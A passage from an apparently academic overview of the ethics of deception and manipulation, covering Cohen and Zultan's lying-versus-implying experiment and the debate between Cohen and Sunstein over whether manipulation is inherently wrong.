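The differences between versions were not statistically significant. In a second experiment, 168 people played ten rounds in each role in a laboratory. Lying and implying were almost equally common, and investors trusted both kinds of message about equally. Fewer consultants deceived by betting, but this difference was not significant either. It may have arisen because they had to give up points to bet.

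Cohen and Zultan argue from how people behaved, without asking anyone which kind of deception was worse. If lying were worse because it betrays more trust, investors should have trusted explicit statements more. If it were worse because it takes more malice to overcome a stronger inhibition, fewer consultants should have lied. Neither happened, so they conclude that the results undermine these reasons for thinking lying is worse, but they do not claim to have refuted the view.

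This seems reasonable, but the game may make lying and implying unusually similar. Everyone knew that the consultant always saw both colours, so "I saw blue" was informative only if it meant "I saw mostly blue", which made it almost equivalent to the lie. Real implicatures, like Mary's, leave more room for doubt about what the speaker meant.

The results also do little to settle whether implying is worse than lying. Cohen and Zultan designed their main tests to detect whether people avoided lying more than other deception, not the reverse. The consultants chose from ready-made messages, so they did not have to work out how to steer the investor's interpretation, and Cohen thinks working this out can make implying manipulative.

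The experiment compares kinds of deception, not deception with manipulation. In all three versions, the misleading consultant conveyed something false about the balls. To test the 2018 ranking, researchers could add a version in which consultants must report the balls accurately but can choose a background colour that makes people overestimate the odds. If consultants used the colour more readily than they lied, that would suggest they found using it easier to excuse, but it wouldn't show that they were right.

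### Manipulation as a social lubricant

Cohen (2025) returns to the morality of manipulation in *The Concept and Ethics of Manipulation*, arguing that manipulation is often morally bad but not inherently so, and that it acts as a "lubricant" for social frictions.

One common objection is that manipulating people always disrespects them, because it treats them as things to control instead of people to reason with. Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation and Respect for Persons*, replies that seeing people as similar to machines need not mean disrespecting them by treating them as objects. Cohen also argues that treating people as rational is compatible with some gentle uses of power over them, and that respect does not always require appealing to reason, as in play. Manipulation can also show respect when it helps people to be polite or protects someone's privacy.

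The legal scholar Cass Sunstein takes the opposite view in a 2025 book on manipulation. He argues that both Kantians and people who care mainly about welfare should agree that manipulation is wrong. Kantians can object that it fails to respect autonomy. Those concerned with welfare can object that manipulation, like lying, replaces people's own choices with those of outsiders, who usually know less about what is good for them. The welfare objection works well against the booking site, which knows little about what each visitor needs, but it is weaker against Nicole, who knew Isaac well.

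Cohen argues in a forthcoming paper, *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, that manipulation is not pro tanto wrong, because no feature that makes acts wrong is present in every case. Some manipulation involves deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, but some involves none of these. Someone like Sunstein could answer that manipulation itself makes acts wrong, just as cruelty does. Cohen's examples of harmless manipulation are a fair reply, since cruelty has no obvious harmless equivalent.

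Even if Cohen is right about manipulation in general, the argument does not carry over to misleading manipulation, the kind that the 2018 paper contrasts with deception. All cases of misleading manipulation do have something in common, because in each one someone intentionally gives another person a false belief. If Fehige and Wessels are right that this harms almost anyone it happens to, then misleading manipulation is nearly always pro tanto wrong, and for one of the reasons deception is.
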